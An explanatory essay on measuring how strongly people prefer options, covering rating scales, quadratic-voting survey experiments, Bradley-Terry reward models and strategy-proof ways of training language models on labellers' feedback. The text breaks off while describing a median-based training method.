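# Measuring how much people care: ratings, choices, budgets and costly signals, and the incentive to exaggerate

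## What strength of preference is and why people have reason to overstate it

Strength of preference, which economists also call preference intensity, is how much a person prefers one option to another. Two residents may both want their town to keep its library, though one would barely notice if it closed and the other goes there every day. An ordinary vote would record that both want to keep it, but not how strongly. Governments, charities, pollsters and companies have tried to measure strength in many ways, including rating scales, prices, queues and fixed budgets of votes. Developers of AI systems now face the same task, because they train those systems on people's judgements and then offer them to many people whose wishes conflict.

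### Three neighbours and two plans

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cam must choose between two plans for a shared garden. Ana gains 9 if they choose plan A. Ben and Cam each gain 3 if they choose plan B. Suppose, for now, that these numbers lie on one scale, so that Ana's gain is three times as large as Ben's. Plan A then produces more total welfare, the sum of everyone's gains and losses, by 9 to 6, but plan B would win a majority vote by two to one.

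The obvious fix is to ask people how much they care, but this gives them a reason to exaggerate. Each neighbour rates the plan they prefer from 0 to 10, and the plan with the higher total wins. If all three are honest, plan A wins by 9 to 6. But if Ben sees that he is about to lose, he can write 7 instead of his true 3, and plan B wins by 10 to 9. If Ana expects this and writes 10, Ben can write 8. Cam can reason in the same way. With two plans, writing a higher number never hurts the plan a person prefers and sometimes makes it win, so all three end up writing 10.

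| | Plan A | Plan B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 | 2 | B |
| Honest reports | 9 | 6 | A |
| Reports once everyone exaggerates | 10 | 20 | B |

The weighted rule has become a majority vote. Ana loses the most, and she can do little about it because her honest report was already close to the maximum. A longer scale would not help her, since all three would write 100 on a scale to 100.

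Exaggeration can also work for a minority. If Ana's true gain from plan A were 4, plan B would be better in total, by 6 to 4. But if she wrote 10 while the other two reported honestly, plan A would win by 10 to 6, and the two honest people would again lose out.

The difficulty extends beyond gardens. Azrieli, Jain and Kim (2025) point out in *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society* that when a group chooses between two options without payments, any rule under which each member does best by reporting honestly must, on average, give a person the same influence however strong a preference she reports.

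With several options, the incentive to give top marks is a little less simple, because a voter also has to decide how to mark her second choice. Full marks might help it beat her favourite, and a zero might let in the candidate she dreads. *Overstating*, a theoretical paper on elections with several candidates, concludes that strategic voters still exaggerate when the electorate is large, but need not when it is small. *Preference Intensity Representation* shows that two kinds of ballot are equivalent in a large election if they have the same extreme ballots, apart from a change of scale. Marks from 0 to 10 and simple approval ticks meet this condition, since the extreme ballots on the 0 to 10 scale contain only tens and zeros. A strategic voter in a large electorate therefore has no use for the marks in between. These results apply to people who see the incentive and act on it, and how many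 people do is an empirical question.

### Rankings and gaps

A majority vote collects ordinal information, which only ranks the options. Ratings such as 9 and 3 are cardinal information, which also gives the size of the gaps between options.

Economists represent a person's preferences with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to the outcomes she prefers. If an observer knows only her ranking, those numbers are nearly arbitrary. Any change that keeps their order represents the ranking equally well, as Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) note in *Utility Engineering*, a study of the preferences of language models. If she ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water, the numbers 100, 2 and 1 fit as well as 3, 2 and 1. To learn how strongly she prefers one drink to another, the observer needs to see choices that depend on the size of the gaps between the numbers.

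### Strength from lotteries

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern found such a choice in the 1940s: the choice between lotteries. Suppose that the neighbours draft a compromise, which Ana ranks below plan A and above plan B. Put plan A at 100 and plan B at 0. Now offer her either the compromise for certain or a lottery ticket that brings plan A with probability p and plan B otherwise. At p = 95% she takes the ticket. At p = 50% she takes the compromise. Somewhere in between she cannot decide, let us say at 80%. The compromise is then worth as much to her as the ticket:

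0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80

So the step from plan B up to the compromise is four times as large as the step from the compromise up to plan A. Another neighbour with the same ranking might waver at 30%, which would put the compromise at 30. On a ballot that collected only rankings, the two neighbours' answers would be identical.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that this works in general if a person's choices meet four conditions. She can compare any two lotteries, and her preferences do not run in circles. For any outcome she ranks between two others, some lottery over those two is exactly as good. Mixing the same third outcome into both options with equal probability does not reverse her choice. There is then a utility scale on which she always picks the lottery with the highest average. In laboratory experiments, people sometimes violate the fourth condition, most famously in the Allais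 paradox. The utility number also combines how much a person values an outcome with how she feels about risk. If Ana dislikes gambling as such, she will keep the compromise even at higher odds of winning the gamble, so it will look more valuable than it would for a bolder person who enjoyed it just as much.

The choice of 100 and 0 was arbitrary. If plan A is set at 60 and plan B at 10 instead, the compromise is at 50 and the steps are 40 and 10, still a ratio of four to one. Temperature scales are similar. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zero points and degree sizes, but the greater of two warmings is the same on both.

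This hardly matters for one person, but it matters a great deal for three. If all of Ben's numbers were multiplied by a thousand, he would make exactly the same choices, so his choices between lotteries can't show whether he cares more than Ana does. Putting her 9 and his 3 on one scale was an assumption, and any rule that adds up gains across people needs a similar one.

A common assumption is that everybody has the same range, from 0 for their worst outcome to 100 for their best. With the original two plans, each neighbour then gives 100 to their favourite and 0 to the other, so plan B wins by 200 to 100. The result is again a majority vote, though this time nobody has exaggerated. When there are only two options, evidence that one person cares more than another has to come from outside that choice.

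### Strength from inconsistent choices

People do not always choose the same thing twice, and their wavering is informative. In a random-utility model, each option has a steady value plus a random part that changes from one occasion to the next, and the person picks whichever option is ahead at that moment. The larger the gap in steady value, the more rarely the random part overturns it. The version that AI developers mostly use is the logit form, also known as the Bradley-Terry model:

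P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uA − uB)))

Here uA and uB are the steady values. A gap of 0 between them gives a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. An observer can also work out the gap from someone's choices, because it equals the logarithm of the odds. Someone who picks tea over coffee on three mornings out of four has a gap of ln 3, about 1.1. If she picks coffee over water nine times out of ten, that gap is ln 9, about 2.2, which is twice as large.

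*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) discusses what such a fit can and cannot recover. Adding the same amount to every value leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the zero is arbitrary here too. The unit comes from the randomness in the person's own choices, which makes the values an unreliable measure of how much people care. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two improvements to an AI system's answer. One removes an obvious spelling mistake, and the other replaces dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. Nearly everyone prefers the improved answer in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model assigns the two improvements the same importance. Choice frequencies track how reliably people see a difference and act on it, which can be high even when the difference is trivial.

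Developers use the Bradley-Terry model to train AI systems on human feedback. They pay people, called labellers, to rate or compare a system's outputs. When labellers choose between pairs of answers, the developer fits a reward model, which gives each answer a score, so that putting the scores into the Bradley-Terry formula makes the labellers' choices as probable as possible. The developer then trains the AI system to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

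In practice most pairs of answers are compared only once, so there is no choice frequency from which to infer the gap in utility. An infinite gap best fits a single choice of A over B taken alone. Kaufmann and colleagues argue that the reward model still captures some strength of preference, because a neural network gives similar scores to similar answers and so combines evidence across many pairs. In their simulations, where they knew the true utilities, the gaps in an ordinary Bradley-Terry model correlated with the true gaps. But they simulated choosers whose choices follow from utility gaps by construction, so the result cannot settle the spelling-mistake objection, which is about whether real people's choices follow from such gaps.

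Whitfill and Slocum asked human labellers to state their willingness to pay for the better answer, meaning how much money the improvement would be worth to them, and then tried to predict those amounts on new examples. Training on the stated amounts gave a squared error about 56% lower than training on choices alone. This is good evidence that the amounts are more than noise, but weaker evidence that they are the right measure of importance, because the test was to predict the stated amounts themselves.

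### Why an AI system might want to know

The first use is in decisions under risk. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a system that must choose between a safe action with mediocre results and a risky one that usually turns out well but occasionally ends in catastrophe. Suppose the risky action succeeds 95% of the time, and the user scores success at 100 and catastrophe at 0. The risky action's expected score is then 95. If she scores the mediocre result at 60, the system should take the risk, but if she scores it at 98, the system should choose the safe action. She ranks the three outcomes the same way in both cases, so a system given only her ranking cannot choose correctly in both.

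Strength of preference also matters when an improvement for some comes at the expense of others. Whitfill and Slocum give an example like the garden one, but with prompts (the requests users type) in place of neighbours. One model is better on a single prompt, where it avoids a critical medical error worth 100. The other model is better on two prompts, by 0.2 each, so it comes out ahead if we only count wins.

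They also prove that no other way of counting comparisons solves the problem. In their example, one model is better on the first of two prompts and another is better on the second. Two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt, but one cares more about the first prompt and the other about the second. Their comparison data are identical, so any training method that uses only comparisons must give them both the same model, which is the wrong one for one of them.

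The loss occurs in practice, at least on a small scale. In one experiment, labellers judged two models that differed on only three prompts, few enough that they could say which model they preferred overall. Training on stated amounts favoured the preferred model in about 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices.

A third benefit is that fewer comparisons are needed. If someone strongly prefers A to C and only weakly prefers A to B, we can infer that she prefers B to C without asking. Kaufmann and colleagues found that their method, which adds signals of strength to the comparisons, matched the ordinary model with only 61 to 83% of the data. Those figures come from simulated choosers, so they show how much data good signals of strength could save, but not how good real signals are.

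The willingness-to-pay study's results carry over only in part to AI systems that serve many people, because its design gave labellers no reason to inflate their amounts. Whitfill and Slocum treat the labels as measurements of a single preference, the developer's, and say they are not combining the preferences of different people. If an AI system serves many people and is known to give more weight to those who care more, its users have a reason to exaggerate, as Ben and Cam do.

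### Kinds of evidence, and what to ask of them

A signal is anything observable that someone reads as evidence of how strong a preference is, and signals differ mainly in how they come about. Some are statements, such as a rating, a stated willingness to pay or an emphatic letter. Others are sacrifices of money, time in a queue, or influence over other decisions, as in quadratic voting, where each extra vote on one issue uses up more of a fixed budget than the last. Still others are traces that people leave unintentionally, such as how long they take to answer or how often they waver. Once people learn that someone is reading these traces, a slow answer or a click can become as deliberate as a rating.

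Three questions help in judging any signal of how much people care. The first is what a person loses by exaggerating, because that loss is what deters everyone from reporting a ten. The second is what else affects the signal. Willingness to pay rises with wealth as well as desire, and a lottery choice reflects caution as well as value. The third is whether the signal compares different people's preferences or only one person's preferences with each other. Ana's 9 on a ten-point scale does badly on all three. She would have lost nothing by answering 10. Her mood, or her habits with such scales, may have shifted her answer by a point or two. Her 9 can be compared with Ben's rating only if both of them mean the same thing by a 9.

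## Rating scales against a budget of votes: a survey experiment with 3,551 Americans

Pollsters have used scales like Ana's since 1932, when the American psychologist Rensis Likert proposed asking people how strongly they agree with a statement and turning their answers into numbers. These questions, called Likert items, are quick and familiar, but a respondent can claim to feel strongly about everything. One alternative is a survey version of quadratic voting.

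Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024) compared the two methods in *Who cares?*. In October 2018 they surveyed 3,551 adult US citizens from an online panel that mirrors the country's population. They asked about ten policies, including stricter gun laws, a wall on the Mexican border, a ban on abortion, a $15 minimum wage, equal pay for women and men, and paid leave for new parents. Each respondent got one of three questionnaires at random.

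### Three ways of asking

One group answered Likert items. For each policy, they said whether they favoured it, opposed it or did neither, and those who took a side then chose "a great deal", "moderately" or "a little". This gives a score from −3 to +3.

Another group answered the same items and also rated how important each issue was to them personally, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). The researchers multiplied the two answers, so someone who favoured a policy a great deal but rated its importance 2 scored 6 out of a possible 15.

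The remaining respondents received 100 credits to buy votes for or against the ten policies. One vote on a policy cost 1 credit, two cost 4, three cost 9, and so on up to ten votes for 100. The economists who designed these prices wanted people to buy votes in proportion to how much they care.

A respondent might spend 97 credits by buying seven votes for gun control (49 credits), five against the abortion ban (25), four for the minimum wage (16) and one on each of the other seven issues (7). An eighth vote for gun control would cost another 15 credits. She has only 3 left, so she would have to give up two of her votes for the minimum wage, which frees 12. Respondents could revise their votes until they were satisfied. Nobody had enough credits to cast more than three votes on every issue.

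### Checking the answers against what people did

Nobody can observe strength of preference directly, so the researchers checked the survey answers against people's actions. They defined a stronger preference for a policy over the status quo as a greater likelihood of giving something up to bring it about. A good questionnaire should therefore rank people from most to least likely to act.

Right after the survey, respondents learned that 40 of about 4,000 participants would win $100. They decided in advance how much of the prize to keep and how much to give to one of four advocacy groups, which campaigned for or against gun control or immigration. The researchers never passed on the donations because they found out too late that they could not use tax-exempt research funds for political purposes. The winners received the full $100. Respondents did not know the donations would not be made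 when they chose, but with odds of about one in a hundred, pledging the whole prize cost them only about $1 on average.

Four months later, 1,569 of them took part in a second wave with two more tasks. In one, they could write to their senators about two real bills, on abortion and on the minimum wage, and the researchers counted the characters. In the other, they divided lottery money between themselves and another participant, a political independent. They then learned that this person had given money to a pro-immigration group and an anti-gun-control group, and they could change their gift. Few Americans hold both views, so most respondents agreed with the independent on one issue and disagreed on the other. A typical Democrat who cut her gift would punish an opponent of gun control but also an ally on immigration, so her choice would depend on which issue she cared about more.

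Donations and letters are also imperfect evidence of how strongly people feel. A rich respondent can give money more easily than a poor one, and a fluent writer will write a longer letter. But the experiment assigned questionnaires at random, so these differences should be about equal across the three groups, and the comparison between questionnaires is fair.

### Which answers predicted action

On gun control, most people who used the rating scale chose the strongest level of support. That group mixes people who would act on their view with people who would not. Suppose that 100 people give the top rating and only 20 of them would donate, at $50 each. The average donation among the 100 is then $10. If a budget of votes leads the other 80 to cast fewer votes, the average among those left at the top rises to $50.

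To measure this, the researchers rescaled each set of answers to run from 0 to 1 and fitted a line relating the answers to each action. A steeper line means a larger difference in behaviour between people at the two ends of the scale. The rating scale did reasonably well, with a positive slope for every action. People who felt "a great deal" for or against gun control gave more to the group on their side than people with milder views.

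The table shows how much steeper the slopes were with the other two questionnaires, in standard deviations of each action, with standard errors in brackets. A difference needs to be at least about twice its standard error for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

| Action | Credits compared with ratings | Ratings plus importance compared with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Donation to a gun group | 0.59 (0.14) | 0.20 (0.10) |
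| Donation to an immigration group | 0.37 (0.13) | 0.19 (0.10) |
| Letter on the minimum wage | 0.03 (0.24) | 0.08 (0.19) |
| Letter on abortion | 0.68 (0.21) | 0.38 (0.17) |
| Cut in the gift, in dollars | 0.46 (0.34) | 0.39 (0.33) |
| Cut in the gift, as a share of it | 0.98 (0.37) | 0.38 (0.33) |

The gap in donations to gun groups between the strongest opponents and the strongest supporters of gun control was about $20 (0.59 standard deviations) wider when the researchers identified them by their credit votes than by their ratings.

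Donations reflect both the direction and the strength of opinion, since supporters and opponents gave to opposite sides. The letters are a purer test of strength, because only their length counted. Credits predicted letter length much better than ratings did on abortion, but no better on the minimum wage. Cavaillé and colleagues report that the credit slopes were at least twice as steep as the rating slopes on all four second-wave measures. That is hard to reconcile with a difference of 0.03 for the minimum wage letters. Both could be true only if ratings barely predicted the length of those letters, yet the researchers describe the rating slopes as large in every case.

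The importance item added less. In the main analysis, it did not significantly improve on the plain scale for any single action, and its slopes were at most 50% steeper. It did improve significantly on the plain scale when the researchers pooled the two donations (p = 0.005), so asking about importance probably helps a little. Credits did significantly better than the importance item on the pooled donations (p = 0.004), but not on the pooled second-wave actions (p = 0.27). The second wave had fewer than half as many respondents, so a real difference there could easily have gone undetected.

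Slopes also depend on how the researchers convert answers to the 0-to-1 scale. They set the ends at seven votes because few people cast more than that on an issue. If they had set them at ten, which the rules allowed, the slope for donations would have been about 40% steeper with practically the same answers. Many people give the top rating but few cast seven votes, so the credit slope compares two rare groups while the rating slope compares two common ones. This can make credits look more informative than they are. Cavaillé and colleagues conclude that the noise grew along with the signal, so the ratio between them stayed fairly stable. The evidence that credits separate people whom a rating scale lumps together at the top is therefore stronger than the evidence that credits predict any one person's behaviour much better.

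Respondents assigned to use credits had to watch a 90-second video that explained the rules, and 6% of them dropped out, compared with 1% in the other groups. Counting duplicate entries as well, the researchers lost 10% of the data from the credits group, compared with 4% for either kind of rating. They found no sign that people of a particular party or ideology were more likely to drop out. Answering the policy questions took about as long with credits as with the two-part ratings.

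### A conclusion that changes with the questionnaire

Scholars of public opinion have long argued that people's views on policy have little to do with their material interests. Cavaillé and colleagues suspected that this finding was partly due to rating scales. Both men and women may favour equal pay because they think it fair, while women have more at stake and so care more. If nearly everyone reports strong support on a scale, little of that difference will show.

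Nearly everyone who used the plain scale strongly supported equal pay. When the importance item was added, women were more likely than men to give the highest combined answer. The relationship was clearer still with credits, where the share of women rose steadily with the number of votes. Likewise, people who had just had a child or planned to have one cast more votes for paid leave than people without young children or plans for any. The researchers found similar patterns for gun control and gun owners, affirmative action and race, and the minimum wage and those likely to gain from it.

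This evidence is useful because a respondent's sex or family plans do not depend on which questionnaire they received, and because it does not rest on small donations or short letters. It is still only a correlation, and women may cast more votes for equal pay out of solidarity with other women as well as concern for their own wages. But a researcher using only the rating scale could have concluded that self-interest hardly matters here, while one using credits would have concluded that it does.

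### What a budget does to the answers

An earlier experiment, *Quadratic voting in the wild* (Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues, 2017), looked more closely at how people respond to the two formats. It surveyed US registered voters in February 2016, again on ten policies and with 100 credits. About 1,100 people used a seven-point rating scale, about 1,050 used credits, and another 1,050 or so used both in turn.

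Ratings often piled up at one end or at both, while credit votes formed something closer to a bell curve. On equal pay, for example, skewness (a measure of lopsidedness, where 0 means symmetrical) was −1.43 with ratings and −0.24 with credits. The budget partly forces the bell shape, which Quarfoot and colleagues count in favour of credits. People without enough credits to vote strongly on everything have to cast some weak votes, even if they feel strongly about every issue.

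The evidence on action is more persuasive. At the end of the survey, respondents were asked which issues they wanted more information on so that they could do something about them. Among people who gave the strongest rating in favour of a policy, 42.3% asked for information, compared with 42.8% of those who cast three or more votes in favour. Within the second group, however, people who cast three votes were less likely to ask than those who cast four or more. This comparison does not depend on how the answers are rescaled, but ticking a box takes even less commitment than pledging lottery winnings.

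People also worked harder on the credit version. On average they changed their answers five times, compared with once for ratings, and spent about 30 seconds longer. Among those who used both formats, 13.1% gave the strongest rating on at least eight of the ten issues, while 7.2% cast three or more votes on that many. One of them gave the strongest rating to every issue except the deportation of illegal immigrants, but with credits put the most weight on guns, Obamacare, abortion and the fight against the Islamic State.

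The limited budget caused its own distortions. Fewer people than expected cast zero votes on an issue, and Quarfoot and colleagues suspect that some respondents spent leftover credits on issues they were neutral about. Completion rates were similar, 68% for ratings and 65% for credits, but respondents liked the credit survey slightly less, scoring it 7.9 out of 10 compared with 8.5 for the rating survey. Some complained that the limit kept them from expressing how they felt.

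### Why one person's 9 need not match another's

Credits can show which of the ten issues a person cares about most, but they show less about how much she cares compared with someone else. Everyone gets 100 credits, so a woman who cares passionately about all ten policies can cast three votes on each, and so can a neighbour who cares a little about all ten. The number of votes on one issue also depends on what else is on the list. If the researchers had added a proposal for a wealth tax, someone who cared about it would have had fewer credits for gun control, even if her feelings about guns were the same. Cavaillé and colleagues did not test the effect of changing the list.

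Two people may mean different things by the same rating, as with Ana's 9. Some people save "extremely important" for a few matters, while others use it freely. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026), a theoretical paper on combining many people's preferences, calls a preference "strong" when the gap in value between two options exceeds a threshold. People can report a strong preference more easily than an exact number, and many existing datasets of preferences include such reports. But the model uses the same threshold for everybody, and a pollster cannot assume that respondents share one.

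Even for one person, the distance between neighbouring answers is a guess. Coding the answers from −3 to +3 assumes that the step from "a little" to "moderately" is as large as the one from "moderately" to "a great deal". In *Hidden Distances*, Knudsen, Høst-Madsen and colleagues (2026) examined the effects of such an assumption in voting-advice applications, which match voters with the candidates whose answers are closest to theirs. They estimate that changing the assumed spacing could shift 4 to 13 of the 175 seats elected in Denmark.

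A researcher can also infer how much people care about an issue without asking them. Alvarez and Morrier (2025) showed candidates with different policy positions to 2,109 registered US voters and measured how much agreeing or disagreeing with a candidate on each issue affected their choices. If a candidate's view on abortion changes many people's choices and her view on taxes changes few, abortion matters more to the group. Cavaillé and colleagues left such methods out of their comparison because they give estimates for groups rather than for each individual.

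Party loyalty distorts ratings in a more systematic way. A Democrat who is lukewarm about gun control may still report strong support, because that is what strong Democrats are expected to say. The political scientist John Zaller called this paying lip service to the party norm. In an online appendix, Cavaillé and colleagues model a respondent who wants to be sincere but is also drawn to some other answer, such as her party's. Her best answer is a weighted average of the two:

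answer = (1 − z) × sincere answer + z × party's answer

Here z is the weight of the second motive. If her sincere support is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, her party's position is 1, and she gives both motives equal weight, she answers 0.65. If her sincere support for paid leave is also 0.65, the two issues look the same on a rating scale.

Under a budget she has to cut some votes, and the model implies that she cuts least on the issues where a false answer would bother her most. If that issue is paid leave, she will cast more votes for it than for gun control, a difference that did not show in her ratings. This assumes that people mind false answers more on issues they care about. Someone who minds disloyalty to her party most would keep her votes for its positions and cut the others, so her credits would measure loyalty instead.

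### What it costs to exaggerate

Respondents give nothing up by exaggerating on a rating scale, just as the three neighbours gave nothing up, or by making up an opinion on the spot. The importance item does not change this, since reaching the top score of 15 takes only a second tick.

With a budget, casting extra votes on one issue leaves fewer for other issues. The respondent who wanted one more vote on gun control, for example, had to give up two on the minimum wage. But this discourages exaggeration only if she cares about the other issues. Someone who cares only about gun control can put all 100 credits into it, and will cast ten votes whether she cares mildly or passionately. If the votes decided something, people might also move credits from issues that seemed already settled to close ones, so their votes would reflect where they thought they could make a difference as well as how much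 they cared.

Neither experiment could show whether people exaggerate to get a policy they want, because the answers decided nothing and respondents had no reason to think a stronger answer would help. Cavaillé and colleagues mention the wish to influence policy as a possible reason for inflated answers, but their experiment didn't test it. Bunching at the top of the scale fits with lip service, but it fits equally well with many people having strong views.

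In *Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?*, Bassetti, Chen and Dias report a later pilot in Brisbane, Australia. They surveyed residents on issues before the city council, using credits in some suburbs and ratings in others, and sent summaries to the councillors. Councillors' votes followed residents' preferences about equally closely under both methods, though with only about 25 councillors the pilot could not have detected a modest difference. The researchers did not test whether residents exaggerated their answers.

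## When labellers steer a language model: why free reports of strength cannot be made truthful

Suppose that ten people label answers for a company's customer-service model. Some of them like short answers and others like a warm tone. One would be pleased if the model recommended the products her brother sells. The company trains a single model on all their labels, so the other nine have to live with whatever one labeller obtains. Methods for combining labels from people who disagree usually assume that everyone labels honestly. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked what happens when some labellers do not. (Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the usual name for training with a reward model.)

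In their model, each answer has a list of features, such as brevity and warmth, and each labeller puts a weight on each feature. An answer's value to her is the sum of its features, each multiplied by her weight for it. She picks one answer from each of a fixed set of pairs, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula. A strategic labeller chooses as if she had different weights. The developer wants the language model that gives the labellers the highest total welfare. A training method is strategy-proof if no labeller can get a language model she likes better by using false weights, whatever the others do.

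These labels record only which answer is better, but the fitted strength of a preference still depends on how consistently a labeller picks the same answer. If a labeller's true gap between two answers is 1, she picks the better one about 73% of the time. If she decides to pick it every time, the fitted gap will be much larger, and she gives up nothing by doing so.

### How one labeller can mislead the training

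Kleine Buening and colleagues use a small example to show that a published method, which fits each labeller's weights and adds them up, is not strategy-proof. Call the labellers Dana and Eli. Dana cares only about brevity and Eli only about warmth, each with a weight of 1. Answer X scores 0.5 on both features, and answer Y scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. If Dana reports honestly, the method picks X, which is worth 1 to the two of them in total, compared with 0.75 for Y.

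But Dana can pretend to dislike warmth as much as she likes brevity by picking the colder of two equally brief answers. X then seems worth nothing to her, so its apparent total drops to 0.5 and Y wins with 0.75. Dana's value rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the true total falls from 1 to 0.75. A similar example shows that a method that favours the worst-off labeller can also be manipulated.

The loss can be far larger. In the paper's worst case, illustrated here with ten labellers, nine value answer X at about 1 each. The tenth gets nothing from X and 0.01 from answer Y. Y is also full of bullet points, which nobody cares about. The method allows weights up to 9, and the tenth labeller claims a weight of 9 on bullet points. Y's reported total is then slightly higher than X's, so the developer trains the model to give Y, and total welfare falls from about 9 to 0.01.

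Kleine Buening and colleagues constructed this example to show how bad the outcome can be, and it assumes that the other nine labellers are honest. If they also exaggerated, they would easily outweigh her, but the weights would no longer measure how much anyone cares.

### Why strength drops out when there are two options

With two options, a short proof shows that no training method can both reward honesty and respond to how strongly labellers say they prefer one.

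Take any rule that turns people's reports into a probability p of choosing plan A over plan B. Hold everyone else's report fixed and look at Ana, who prefers A. Her expected value is

uB + p × (uA − uB)

where uA and uB are what the two plans are worth to her. Since uA is larger than uB, she wants p to be as high as possible. This is true whether the gap is 9 or 0.9. If some report would give her a higher p than her honest one, she would send it. So under a strategy-proof rule, every report that favours A must produce the same p, and a report of 9 has no more effect than a report of 0.9. The same reasoning applies to people who prefer B. The rule can take account of which plan each person prefers, and it can even give some people more votes than others, but it can't take account of how strongly they say they prefer it.

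Azrieli and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a weaker requirement, that honesty be best on average over what the others might report.

The proof assumes that only p is at stake. This assumption fails when reports involve a payment or when labellers must divide a fixed budget of votes among several decisions.

### Three or more options

With a third option, such as the neighbours' compromise, a person can gain by misreporting her ranking as well as her strength. The philosopher Allan Gibbard (1973) and the economist Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved a theorem about rules that always pick a single winner without using chance. If at least three options can win and people may rank them in any order, the only strategy-proof rules are dictatorships, in which one particular person's favourite always wins. Gibbard's version covers any kind of ballot, including marks out of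 ten, so asking for scores instead of rankings does not help. Unless one person decides everything, somebody's best ballot will sometimes depend on what she expects the others to do.

The economist Aanund Hylland (1980) studied rules that take a number from each person for every option and return a probability for each option. Hylland assumed that there are at least three options, that people can report any numbers, and that the rule always picks an option if everybody ranks it first. Under these assumptions, the only strategy-proof rules are random dictatorships, which draw one person with probabilities fixed in advance and choose her favourite. The numbers she gave the other options make no difference. If Ana, Ben and Cam each gave a compromise 95 out of 100 but ranked something else first, the rule would never choose it.

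Kleine Buening and colleagues used such theorems to show a limit on what honest training can achieve. They conclude that with k labellers, any strategy-proof method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best possible total value. Suppose ten labellers each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to that labeller and almost nothing to the others, and all share a second choice worth 0.99 to each. The second choice would give a total of 9.9, but a random dictatorship picks somebody's favourite, for a total of about 1.

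For rules that use chance, their proof assumes that every strategy-proof rule is a mixture of dictatorships and votes between two fixed options, but there are others. For example, a developer could draw a labeller at random and toss a coin between her two favourite answers. She would have no reason to lie, and the shared answer would win half the time. That rule does just as badly if everyone ranks the shared answer third instead of second, so the bound probably holds, but proving it takes a longer argument than theirs.

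### A lottery that rewards honest strengths

Hylland's theorem covers only rules that always pick an option if everyone ranks it first. Without that condition, a rule can elicit some information about strengths. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) describes the "responsive lotteries" of Uriel Feige and Moshe Tennenholtz (2010), in which a person reports her values for several outcomes and receives one of them at random, with odds that depend on her report. Feige and Tennenholtz chose the odds so that an honest report gives her the best lottery.

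A quadratic formula does this for three options. Set her favourite at 1 and her worst option at 0, and let v be the value she reports for the middle one. The lottery gives

- her favourite with probability (4 − v²)/6
- the middle option with probability (1 + 2v)/6
- the worst option with probability (1 − v)²/6

If the middle option is worth t to her and she reports v, her expected value is (4 + t + t² − (v − t)²)/6. Only the last term depends on v, so a misreport lowers her expected value by (v − t)²/6.

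Ana put plan A at 100, the compromise at 80 and plan B at 0. The table shows what she would get from three different reports.

| Ana's report for the compromise | Plan A | Compromise | Plan B | Expected value to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 80.0 |
| 80 (honest) | 56.0% | 43.3% | 0.7% | 90.7 |
| 100 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% | 90.0 |

If Ana plays down the compromise to help plan A, she also raises the chance of plan B, and loses on balance. But using the lottery to learn how strongly she prefers each option leaves her more than 9 points worse off than simply giving her plan A, which would be worth 100 to her.

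Like other choices between lotteries, Ana's report doesn't show whether she cares more than Ben does. If a group drew one neighbour at random and ran her lottery, everyone would report honestly, but they might not get plan A even if all three ranked it first.

*Truthful approximations to range voting* (2013) uses the quadratic lottery to show that, with three candidates, a strategy-proof rule that uses strengths can guarantee a larger share of the best possible total than any strategy-proof rule that uses only rankings. At the time, nobody had a complete description of the strategy-proof rules that use strengths.

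### Averages and medians

Labellers sometimes decide on a level instead of choosing between options. Suppose three labellers rate how formal a model should be, from 0 to 100, and each wants the final setting to be as close as possible to her true rating. Their true ratings are 40, 50 and 90.

If the developer takes the mean, the setting is 60. The first labeller finds this too formal, and by saying 0 she can lower it to 46.7, much closer to her 40. If the developer takes the median, the setting is 50, and it stays at 50 whatever number below 50 she gives. She could move it only by saying more than 50, which would take it further from 40. Similarly, the third labeller wants a higher setting but can only lower the median.

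The median resists exaggeration because it doesn't depend on how far the other reports are from it. The 90 could be 51 or 100 and the median would still be 50. This protects the others from a labeller who overstates her view, but it also means that a sincere 90 counts for no more than a 51. If a labeller's harm grows in proportion to the distance from her target, the median does better than the mean, with a total distance of 50 compared with 60. If harm grows with the square of the distance, the mean does better, with a total squared distance of 1,400 compared with 1,700.

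The protection also depends on labellers caring about the level itself. If the developer uses median ratings to choose between two answers, a labeller cares about which answer wins, so she again has a reason to exaggerate.

Exaggeration spreads when reports are averaged. *The Battling Influencers Game*, by Wu, Zhu and colleagues, studies several parties who each try to pull a weighted average towards a different target. In every equilibrium, meaning a set of reports where no party would gain by changing only its own, at most one party stops short of an end of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 6, two parties with targets on opposite sides of the midpoint report 0 and 6, and the average is 3, which neither wanted. If their targets are 1 and 2, the first reports 0 and the second reports 4. The second gets exactly 2, but only by reporting a number above the midpoint when its target is below it.

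With the three formality ratings, the reports end up at 0, 50 and 100. Their mean is 50, the same as the median of the honest ratings, so the developer who hoped to use the distances between ratings has lost them even by taking the mean. The mean of the reports doesn't always match the honest median. If the two lower targets had been 10 and 20, both labellers would have reported 0 while the third still reported 100, and the mean would have been 33.3 rather than 20.

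Wu and colleagues assume that the developer averages, and that each party knows this and can see how the others act. Labellers who never see each other's answers would find it harder to reach the equilibrium, though it is often obvious which way to exaggerate.

### Training with a cautious median

Kleine Buening and colleagues base their own training method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, on the median. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a labeller's choices most probable. The method works in four steps.

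1. The developer estimates each labeller's weights separately from her own choices.
2. Around each estimate, the developer marks out the range of weights that would also fit those choices reasonably well.
3. For each feature, the developer takes the median weight across labellers. Since each labeller's weights could lie anywhere in her range, this gives a set of possible medians.
4. The developer trains the model that does best under the least favourable median in that set. This caution is the "pessimistic" part.

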